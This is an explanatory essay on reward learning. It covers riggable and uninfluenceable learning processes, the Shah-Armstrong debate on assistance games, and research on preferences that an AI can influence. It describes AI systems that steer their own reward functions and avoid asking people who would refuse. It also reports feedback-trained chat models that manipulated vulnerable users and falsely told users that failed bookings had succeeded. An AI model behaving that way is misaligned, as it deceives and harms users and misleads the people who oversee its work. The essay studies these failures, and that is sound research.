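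A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the reward function and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

Suppose the child believes that the parents agree, and that they are equally likely to favor banker or doctor. The rule η then gives R_B in the banker environment and R_D in the doctor environment. The child can find out which environment is real by asking either parent, but can do nothing to change which one it is.

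Unriggability is a weaker condition. It concerns the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities they have at the end of a history:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

A process is unriggable if, from any point h_m that the history has reached, the agent expects the same average whatever it does next. In other words, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h)

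Suppose now that the child considers all four combinations of answers equally likely. Each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks. The process is therefore unriggable, but it isn't uninfluenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of R_D. For the process to be uninfluenceable, η would have to give both R_B and R_D a probability of 1 in this environment, which is impossible.

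Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to R_B and a reward of 10, and asking the father leads to R_D and a reward of 1. The process is riggable because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

| What the child believes about the answers | Expected reward function after asking the mother | Expected reward function after asking the father | Type of process |
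|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

The child follows the same rule in all three cases, so a designer can't tell whether a process is riggable by inspecting the rule alone. Riggability also depends on the agent's beliefs about the environment, which needn't be as extreme as in the last row. If the child thought the mother had a 60% chance of saying "banker" and the father 40%, asking the mother would be worth 6.4 and asking the father 4.6. The child would still have a bad reason to prefer asking the mother, which is that she is more likely to give the answer that leads to a higher reward.

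*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's plain-language account of the paper, compares unriggability to the conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose a tossed coin decides between two reward functions. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain of one of them, but averaged over both outcomes, its belief is still 50–50, the same as if it hadn't looked. But if the agent can place the coin heads up or tails up itself, it can choose its own reward function.

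### How the two conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Before it sees the evidence, an agent's expected future probability for an environment equals its present probability, whichever policy it follows. If the environment alone settles the reward function, the same is true of the reward functions:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(μ | h_m, ξ) × P(R | η, μ)

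The policy π does not appear on the right-hand side, so the agent can't change its expected conclusion by choosing a different policy. Shah argues that the same holds in an assistance game, which excludes rigging because its reward parameter is fixed from the start.

The converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, provided that the set of environments is large enough. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, they construct the counterpart by assigning one reward function to each environment:

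| Parents' answers | Reward function in the counterpart |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B |
| One of each | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D |

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", two environments remain equally likely, one where both parents say "banker" and one where only she does. The average of their reward functions is R_B, as under the original rule. The same holds for the other three answers. The child is now learning a fixed fact about the world, but some of the reward functions are odd. When both parents say "banker", the reward function penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for.

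The two processes differ once the agent can get information from elsewhere. As *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains, a process that is unriggable but influenceable generally becomes riggable at that point. Suppose the child overhears that the mother will say "doctor". Asking her now leads to R_D for certain, while the father is still equally likely to give either answer. Asking the mother is worth 1 and asking the father is worth 5.5, so the child can rig the process by choosing whom to ask. In the uninfluenceable counterpart, the two remaining environments average to R_D whichever parent the child asks. An AI that can investigate people before consulting them would often be in this child's position.

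### Giving up reward on every hypothesis

A riggable process can make an agent do something that is worse under every reward function it is considering. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her and receives 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would bring only 1. Yet asking the father would have avoided that loss under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

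An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is sure to earn less than another under every reward function the agent might adopt. Both policies lead to the same expected reward function, so the worse one can't make up for its lower reward by leading to an easier reward function, and its value is therefore lower.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged.

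The proof constructs such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, there is some point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. The relabelling gives these functions the following scores:

| Action | Score under the function that a leads to | Score under the function that a′ leads to |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 |
| a′ | 2 | 0 |

The example is constructed so that a′ scores one point more than a under every reward function the agent could adopt, including these two. The agent still takes a, because taking a leaves it with the first function and a score of 1, while taking a′ leaves it with the second and a score of 0.

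The theorem implies that a designer with a riggable process has to rely on the rewards happening to be harmless. They can be. For example, if banking and medicine paid the same, the child would have no reason to favour one parent. But relying on this is unwise when some hypotheses are much easier to satisfy than others, as in the heroin case.

### Unriggable learning can still go wrong

A chess-playing agent shows how little unriggability guarantees. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. If it presses the switch and plays white, it gets a reward when black wins.

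The process is unriggable, because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with each reward function whether or not it presses the switch. The agent should still press it, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. Unriggability restricts how often each reward function comes up on average, but not the circumstances in which it does, so the agent can reverse everything its designer wanted it to learn.

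By the partial converse, this process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same best policy. That counterpart needs environments in which the coin would land differently depending on whether the agent presses the switch, which is why Armstrong calls some of the environments in such constructions "impossible". So an uninfluenceable process does not guarantee good behaviour either, because the facts that settle the reward function may be the wrong ones.

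Armstrong makes a similar point with the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, this counts as a proper learning process, even though the answer is a lie half the time. The AI can rig the seemingly better method of working out which guard is honest and accepting an answer only from him. Suppose death is easier to provide, and the AI is nearly sure that the red guard is honest and will say "cake". It can then put off becoming certain, or take control of the guard and force him to say "death".

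In a comment on Armstrong's post, Koen Holtman argues that even a perfectly uninfluenceable process can reward manipulation. Suppose the designer makes the AI certain from the outset that the right reward function is the amount the person smiles. Nothing the AI does can change this, so the process is unriggable, but the AI has a strong incentive to drug the person into smiling. Holtman wants further constraints that separate the person's state of mind from the rest of the environment, so that the AI has no incentive to act on it. He also worries that if an AI can in fact influence its reward function, a prior that rules this out may include strange assumptions about the world, though he didn't find an example that made the danger clear.

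Holtman's objection is sound, but it concerns a different fault from riggability, which lets an AI abandon the right reward function for an easier one. In his example, the AI faithfully pursues the wrong reward function. An AI that was certain of R_H from the start would give heroin without rigging anything, so a designer who prevented rigging would still need a suitable prior and bridging assumption.

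### The counterfactual construction

Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what is in the envelope, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. But the designer could ask for the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that about what the envelope would have contained.

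The general construction needs a default policy, which the designer picks in advance. For each environment, the agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced and applies the original learning rule to them. With π now standing for the default policy, this gives

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The result depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the AI actually does. For example, an AI could serve the preferences the person would have expressed if the AI had done nothing but cook and answer letters. Giving the person heroin would change what they ask for, but the AI would still serve the same preferences.

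This construction works only if people would express their preferences well under the default policy and the original rule interprets those expressions correctly, so the bridging assumption is still necessary. For example, if an acquaintance would have given the person heroin anyway, the AI would consult someone already dependent on it. The AI also needs a good enough model of the world to estimate events that never happen. Armstrong and colleagues add that terms such as "asking" and "parent" need exact definitions, a difficulty known as the symbol grounding problem.

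Making the learning process uninfluenceable also conflicts with the original reason for learning online. If people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designer must therefore settle rigorously in advance what they would otherwise have left for later correction. Armstrong and colleagues raise the possibility of an "almost unriggable" process that would be easier to specify and change, but leave it to future research.

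They also describe an algebraic method that makes a process unriggable by adding a correction after each action. Suppose one action always leads to the reward function R, and another leads to R or R′ with equal probability. If the first action is the default, the method changes the outcomes of the second to 1.5R − 0.5R′ and 0.5R + 0.5R′, which average to R. The agent can no longer gain by steering, but half the time the second action gives it a reason to work against R′, even though R′ was one of the original candidates.

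The counterfactual construction also determines which version of the person the AI should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models cases where an AI changes what a person actually wants, so that their earlier and later reward functions judge the same event differently. The paper compares eight notions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be impractically risk-averse. For example, an AI that served only the preferences a person would have had without it might never introduce them to music, even if they would have come to love it with the AI's help.

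### Experiments in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts one square east of the father and two squares west of the mother. A pile of money directly north of the agent is worth 10 under R_B, and a stethoscope directly south is worth 1 under R_D. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering their square, and the first answer settles its reward function. If it asks nobody, it stays evenly divided between R_B and R_D. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

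The researchers trained two agents with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. The standard agent uses the learning rule unchanged. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of going east three times, which leads to the mother and then into the wall, so its correct reward function is the one the mother would name. The researchers also treated the mother's answer as correct when comparing the agents. They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

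| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent learns to do | Standard agent's reward by its own measure | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
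| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but under the rule it can become certain of R_B only by hearing her answer. It therefore takes four extra steps to ask a pointless question, which sacrifices a little reward under both hypotheses compared with going straight to the money.

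In the second, more worrying case, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but the rule keeps the probability of R_B at 50% as long as it asks neither. Taking the money without asking therefore has an expected reward of 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the step. If the agent asked, it would be left with R_D, under which it could earn less than 1. So it takes the money without asking, and because R_D is correct, its true reward is −0.1. An AI that could foresee that a person would refuse heroin would have a similar reason not to ask them.

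When all four combinations are equally likely, asking the father takes three steps in all and asking the mother takes five. The standard agent saves two steps by asking the father, but he is wrong about half the time, and the agent then receives only the penalty for its steps. Its true reward is less than half of what it appears to be. If the parents always agree, the two agents have the same learning process and converge on the same behaviour.

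These experiments show that a simple learner finds the strategies the theory predicts. They don't show that the counterfactual agent is better at finding out what is right, because the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct and chose the default policy to match. If the father had been the better judge, the counterfactual agent would reliably have followed the wrong parent's answer.

### Language models trained on user feedback

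Language models are a less artificial source of evidence, because developers have begun to train them on users' reactions, which the models' answers can influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn positive ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model held new conversations, collected ratings and trained on them, and the updated model started the next round.

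The model began with safety training and behaved well in most situations. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. It also learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

Another of their tests has much the same structure as the heroin case. A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they do it, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful step. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. But they also found that when only 2% of users in simulated therapy conversations responded well to harmful encouragement,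 the model learned to identify those users from cues in their background. It encouraged them and treated everyone else appropriately.

The usual remedies were unreliable. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking test the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking. Public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

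These results support the worry that a system trained on people's feedback will learn to influence those people, but they are weaker evidence about riggability. The reward in these experiments was always a positive rating, so the model never switched reward functions. Holtman's smiling example is similar, because the reward function is fixed and the person changes. The process becomes riggable if a developer treats ratings as evidence about what users want and adopts whatever the ratings appear to support, because the model's answers then affect the developer's conclusion. The theory also assumes an agent that foresees how its actions will change its reward function, whereas these models were trained on conversations of one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

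In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji. They trained chat models partly on this prediction and tested them on live users, with at least a million prompts per version. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn.

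Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with "bye" in the original data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chat model exploited this association, but it didn't steer its own learning. Han and colleagues had finished the reward model before they trained the chat model, so the chat model's replies couldn't alter it. The problem was the bridging assumption that a heart measures how good a reply is. The chat model could steer its learning if the developer retrained the reward model on users' reactions to the new chat model, then used it to train the chat model again.

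OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale in April 2025. It released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it called this explanation an early assessment. It had released the update partly because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. User approval was therefore used both to train the model and to help judge whether it was ready.

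Neither case shows that a model changed what people wanted rather than how they reacted. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems which learn individual preferences might gradually shift them in commercially or politically useful directions, and calls this "preference laundering". The paper doesn't measure whether this happens.

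A model can also affect its future training by attracting some users and putting off others. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. One model in each pair received 90% of its feedback from Democrats and 10% from Republicans, and the other received the reverse.

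Across three families of models, the paired models gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. Some of these differences may be random, because the researchers did not train pairs on identical feedback for comparison. But in all five runs for each family, the average difference matched the political leaning of the feedback. The researchers then simulated the whole cycle, in which models attract different users, learn from them and move further apart. The 90–10 split was a stress test, not an estimate of how divided the users of real chatbots are.

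What a model learns in this simulation depends on its own behaviour, so the process can drift in one direction without any agent steering it or any model trying to choose its audience. In a further test on a small model, Törnberg and colleagues replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population. The share of questions on which the paired models disagreed fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. They ran each condition only once, but the result fits the theory, because a model's behaviour can't bias its training by changing who uses it if the feedback comes from the same population either way.

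## Whether a single Bayesian agent avoids the problem

An agent with a riggable learning process can raise its score by choosing which evidence it sees. In the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Shah argued that an AI playing an assistance game has no reason to do this, even if it badly misunderstands people. Armstrong answered that such an AI could still end up giving people heroin, which can be true even if Shah is right.

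### An estimator and an actor

Shah began with a two-part design that he thought Armstrong was right about. An estimator updates the probabilities of the reward functions by Bayes' rule, assuming that the person is noisily rational. At the end, it scores everything that happened using its final probabilities. An actor with an accurate model of the world chooses the AI's actions to get the highest score from the estimator.

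Suppose the estimator ignores dependence, like the first AI in the earlier example. It gives R_H a prior of 5% and expects a request for more heroin with probability 90% under R_H and 10% under R_N. This time, the AI itself decides whether to give the first dose. According to the estimator's model, the probability that the person then asks for more is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

A request would raise the probability of R_H to 32%, and silence would lower it to 0.6%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these average 5%, which is the estimator's starting probability.

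The actor knows about dependence, so it puts the probability of a request at 90%. It therefore expects the estimator to end at

0.9 × 32% + 0.1 × 0.6% = 29%

With the usual payoffs, the estimator scores the dose at 110p − 10, where p is its final probability for R_H. The actor's expected score is about 22 for giving the dose and 1 for ordinary help, so it gives the dose. If it had planned with the estimator's 14%, its expected score for the dose would have been −4.5, and it would have chosen ordinary help.

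Armstrong and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. The algorithm indirectly earns reward when the user enters the right password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

Shah couldn't see why anyone would combine a smart actor with a dumb estimator that has a different objective. The same question had come up in the discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), where one commenter argued that an AI with a single model would have no reason to manipulate anyone. Such an AI would take a person's words at face value only if it failed to recognise that its own actions had influenced them, and then it would have no reason to use that influence. The commenter thought manipulation could arise only if the designer specified directly how the AI should update on what it hears, without a model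 of why people say things, or let the person's preferences depend on the AI's actions.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Shah's alternative is a single policy. The designer writes down an assistance game that models the world well but wrongly assumes that people are noisily rational, finds the optimal policy for that game, and deploys it. Shah's argument that this policy won't rig its learning starts from the premise that the person has one true reward function, which stays the same throughout the game. He adds that an optimal policy must act as if the AI were using Bayes' rule to learn that function. The rest is the conservation of expected evidence. For any reward function R, action a and possible observation e,

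Σ_e P(e | a) × P(R | e, a) = Σ_e P(R, e | a) = P(R)

The last step holds because the AI's action can't affect R. The AI therefore can't expect to move towards R_H or plan to benefit from doing so.

We can also see the difference between the two designs in what they maximise. The actor maximises

Σ_h P_actor(h | π) × Σ_R P_estimator(R | h) × R(h)

where h is a complete history and π is the AI's policy. The assistance-game policy uses one distribution in both places, and the expression then becomes

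Σ_R P(R) × Σ_h P(h | R, π) × R(h)

The weight on each reward function is now its prior probability, which no policy can change. The kind of rigging Shah describes can therefore happen only if the AI plans with a different model from the one it learns with.

The argument is valid, but the model it assumes may still be false. Shah expects his single policy to try to learn what people want, get it wrong and act on the mistake. For example, it might give someone heroin to check whether they like it, and conclude that they do when they ask for more.

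In the heroin case, giving the first dose as an experiment lowers the AI's expected reward by 5.5, from 1 to −4.5. The AI assigns a 14% chance to the person then asking for more, although in fact they almost certainly will. After a request, it would expect about 25 from giving heroin again, instead of 1 from ordinary help, so the chance of a request adds about 3.4 to the expected reward of each later decision. The AI should therefore give the first dose if at least two more decisions will follow and it has no way to learn with a smaller loss of reward.

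If the AI can ask beforehand, and thinks the answer is just as reliable, it will ask. A refusal lowers the probability of R_H to 0.6%. Even a request after a dose would then raise it only to 5%, below the 10% at which giving heroin becomes worthwhile, so the AI no longer has a reason to give a dose as an experiment. The actor in the two-part design would avoid asking, because it can foresee a refusal that would lower its score. Shah's distinction therefore has practical consequences, at least while the AI, under its mistaken model, still expects honest answers.

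That model would soon make bad predictions. An AI that watched many people after a first dose would find that 90% asked for more, instead of the 14% it expected. If it kept its likelihoods and revised only its estimate of how many people want heroin, it could match the 90% only by concluding that everyone does. If it could also revise the likelihoods, it might discover dependence instead, but the data alone wouldn't favour that explanation. Shah says it is unclear what his policy would do where the real world differs from the game, because that depends on how the policy generalises.

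### Assistance and reward learning

The two-part design is an extreme form of reward learning, in which an AI infers a reward function and then optimises it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a simple version that alignment researchers once discussed. In that version, developers would collect a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use IRL to recover a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI to maximise it. In an assistance game, the AI instead tries to maximise the person's unknown reward function from the start, and learns about that function because knowing more helps it do so.

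This difference matters even without manipulation. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, studies a robot that enters an environment where people have been living and infers their preferences from how they have left it. A robot that simply optimised the inferred reward would have a "status quo bias", strongly preferring to keep everything as it found it. Shah therefore has the robot maximise a reward function known only to the human. The robot uses its inferences from the environment as a prior, which it can revise as it interacts with the person.

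Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Armstrong's post, pointed out that an assistance game, unlike IRL, also assumes that the person is trying to help the AI. If such a person knew that they most wanted a second dose of heroin, they would try to tell the AI.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, present assistance games as a way to remove the incentives for deception in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. They say researchers have explored these games only in simple settings, partly because larger ones involve intractable decisions under uncertainty. Shah's argument assumes an optimal policy, and an approximate one could deviate from it in ways the argument doesn't cover. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues offer efficient algorithms with guarantees, measured against a fraction of what the best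 pair of policies would have achieved. But their algorithms select the human's policy as well as the assistant's, so the guarantees don't apply to a person who acts on impulse.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people know their own reward function. In its model, a robot helps a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns how rewarding each one is from the rewards received.

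This is more realistic for many choices, but it could make the heroin case worse. If the AI thinks that someone who has never tried heroin doesn't know whether they would want it, it will treat their refusal as weak evidence and a request after the first dose as a discovery of what they want. In his exchange with Armstrong, Shah allowed for a similar case, in which the person wants heroin throughout the game but doesn't know it. He ruled out a case in which the person doesn't want heroin at the start of the game but does later.

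### Compound reward functions

Armstrong's main reply, in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, was that a single agent doesn't need to trick any part of itself. Suppose the AI learns that someone would refuse heroin if asked first, but would ask for more after a dose. Its estimator and actor now both have all the relevant information. If they also assume that the person knows and rationally pursues a fixed reward function, they need one that explains both the refusal and the request.

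A compound reward function can do this. One example is R_F, under which heroin is bad for the person if the AI asks first, but very good if the AI gives it without asking. In the table, each hypothesis is assumed to predict the person's behaviour with 90% reliability, and R_F has a prior of only 1%.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Refuses if asked first | Asks for more after a dose | Posterior after both facts |
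|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_N (doesn't want heroin) | 94% | 90% | 10% | 87% |
| R_H (wants heroin) | 5% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| R_F (wants it if not asked first) | 1% | 90% | 90% | 8% |

Before learning these facts, the AI assigned 6% probability to the hypotheses on which an unrequested dose is worth 100. Afterwards it assigns them 13%, above the threshold of 10%. The dose now has an expected reward of 4.3, compared with 1 for ordinary help, so the AI gives it without asking. It already knows what the person would say, and if R_F is true, asking would spoil the reward from the heroin.

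Because this AI uses one model and updates by Bayes' rule, nothing it does can change the probability it expects to assign to R_F. But to an observer, its behaviour looks just like that of the actor that avoided the question to influence the estimator.

Real people would be harder to explain than this. Armstrong adds that rephrasing could change the answer to the first question to a yes and the answer to the second to a no, and that the first change is easier to bring about. An AI that assumes people are rational has to add a condition to the reward function for each such fact. In the 2016 discussion, he gave the example of someone who says at gunpoint that they are perfectly happy. A sensible model implies that they are lying, while a model that assumes rationality implies that they enjoy the threat.

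The problem comes from assuming that people dependent on a drug are rational, not from being Bayesian. Armstrong also says that being Bayesian makes matters worse, because a non-Bayesian AI could refuse to draw any conclusion from something it had forced on a person. But the earlier AI that allowed for dependence was fully Bayesian, and it also learned nothing from a request.

His more general point survives this correction. Take any learning process ρ, riggable or not, and define a single reward function over complete histories:

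W(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

An agent that is certain of W from the beginning ranks policies exactly as the learning agent does, because the learning agent values a policy by the expected value of W. The certain agent satisfies the conservation of expected evidence because it never changes its mind. But if the learning agent would force someone to say "death" because death is easier to provide than cake, the certain agent would too. Requiring the reward function to stay fixed therefore excludes no behaviour by itself. It helps only if the prior gives functions like W little or no weight.

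### Medical consent, hunger and strawberries

Armstrong objects to giving every compound reward function a probability of zero, because people really do have such preferences. For example, someone may want an operation that would improve their health, but only if they consent to it. An AI that served this preference would have a reason to persuade them to consent, just as the AI in the cake example has a reason to influence what the person says. Yet few people would call the preference itself illegitimate. Armstrong says the fundamental difficulty is defining which means of persuasion are acceptable and what counts as genuine consent.

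A ban on compound reward functions would also depend on how a designer wrote the function down. For example, people want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. A designer could write this as two reward functions with a condition that switches between them, or as a single function that rewards being comfortably fed. If both versions give the same score to every course of events, an AI will act the same way under either, but the ban would rule out only the first.

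Still, perhaps the AI should respect a later want only if the person accepts it in advance. Someone who has just eaten will agree that they should have food tomorrow, but someone who refuses heroin doesn't want the AI to supply it after a dose has changed their mind.

Armstrong's next example shows why this test is too strict. Someone feels sick at the thought of strawberries and correctly says that they wouldn't enjoy one now. The AI knows that after a few tries, strawberries would become their favourite food. It talks the person into trying some, and they come to love strawberries. Most people would find this acceptable, but they would object if the AI did the same with heroin. They would also object to an AI that prevented people from ever developing new tastes.

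A commenter on *Heroin model* made a similar substitution, in which the AI gives someone a single sock and they then look for another. The formal structure can be the same as in the heroin case, but nobody minds. The difference is in how we judge the origin of the new want and whether we think it is good for the person. Armstrong adds that arguing and forcing might be almost the same for a very powerful AI, since it could predict the result of either. He concludes that the designer has to put the distinction into the bridging assumption.

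### Where Shah and Armstrong agreed

Shah replied that his claim was only about rigging. He meant that if an AI has an optimal policy for an assistance game, nobody should worry that it will rig its learning relative to that game's prior. He accepted that a sufficiently complicated reward function can account for any behaviour, and that a bad prior or update rule would still lead to bad behaviour. He did not object to Armstrong's claim that the AI would learn false things if it wrongly assumed that people know their own reward function. He also said that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" the challenge of people who learn new preferences.

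Armstrong added a note to his post saying that he seemed to have misunderstood Shah's point. He agreed that an AI can't rig its learning if the prior and the updates concern things beyond its influence. But a learning process can appear to meet this condition when it doesn't. For example, an AI that starts at 50–50 between cake and death and updates on what its programmer says can rig the result by influencing the programmer.

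He also conceded that an assistance game is slightly safer than plain IRL, because it lets the person say that they don't want heroin. He expects this advantage to disappear as AIs become more capable, because an AI that can predict the person's whole policy learns nothing from the conversation. Even if someone objects to heroin in time, the AI may already have worked out that people can be pushed into endorsing things they would have wanted to avoid. It could then exploit this in another case that nobody has thought to mention.

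Shah was right about the AI's incentives, and designers can use his distinction to decide what to repair. If the AI's planning model differs from its learning model, the fix is to use a single model for both. If the AI misinterprets people even with a single model, it needs a better bridging assumption. Armstrong was also right that the person may receive heroin in either case, but his post doesn't propose a bridging assumption that would prevent this.

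### When the AI changes what a person wants

So far, the person's true reward function has stayed the same, even when the AI misread it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, drops this assumption. The paper extends the standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, by letting the person's reward function change along with the rest of the world:

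T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. θ stands for everything that affects how the person judges events, including their beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function.

In one example, Bob would rather not see conspiracy theories, and scores the first one the AI shows him at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at 100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will show him conspiracy theories whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would want the AI never to show them before he becomes a believer, but always to show them afterward. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

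A designer could include θ in the state of the world and write one fixed reward function over everything, much as Armstrong treats hunger. An AI could then be perfectly Bayesian about that function, but the designer would still have to decide how much each version of Bob counts. According to the paper, a different story with the same mathematics can also make the influence seem desirable, as Armstrong found with strawberries.

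The table applies the paper's eight objectives to the heroin case over three consecutive decisions. Someone who isn't dependent on heroin scores it at −10, while someone who is dependent scores it at 100. Both score ordinary help at 1 and no action at 0. One dose causes dependence, which lasts only as long as the AI keeps supplying the drug.

| Objective | How it judges the AI's actions | Person who has never had heroin | Person already dependent |
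|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at each moment | Heroin | Heroin |
| Final reward | By the reward function the person ends up with | Heroin | Heroin |
| Initial reward | By the reward function the person starts with | Help | Heroin |
| Natural shifts | By the reward functions the person would have had without the AI | Help | One dose, then help |
| Constrained real-time | At each moment, but the AI may not change how the person's preferences develop | Help | Help |
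| Myopic | At each moment, ignoring the future | Help | Heroin |
| Privileged | By a reward function the designer chooses (here R_N) | Help | Help |
| ParetoUD | No possible reward function may rate the policy below inaction | Help | Help |

Several of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that maximise clicks, and final reward to RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it. Final reward treats flattery as success if it wins over the judge. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it can resemble initial reward, which may lock people into what they wanted at training time. Retraining later may not help, because the person may by then ask to stay as they are.

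Even initial reward can leave an AI with an incentive to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but if he does, he will hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write, which changes what he wants, and then keep him writing while he is miserable.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem in general either. In the heroin case, an AI using real-time reward wouldn't give heroin to someone who isn't dependent if it planned for only one decision, but it would give the first dose if it planned for two. The paper proves more generally that, in a simple class of cases where one irreversible change is possible, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it. Clickbait,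 by contrast, gets an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less, so only an AI that plans ahead has a reason to avoid it.

The three objectives under which the AI should help in both columns have their own drawbacks. The privileged objective works here because we chose R_N, which the AI could not have done from the person's changing preferences alone. Under the constrained objective, the AI may not alter how anyone's preferences develop, so it would have to leave the person who dislikes strawberries as they are.

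Carroll and colleagues propose a more permissive alternative, ParetoUD. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, meaning that every reward function the person could come to have scores the AI's policy at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that it can't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. In the heroin case, ordinary help passes, but giving heroin fails because R_N scores it lower than doing nothing.

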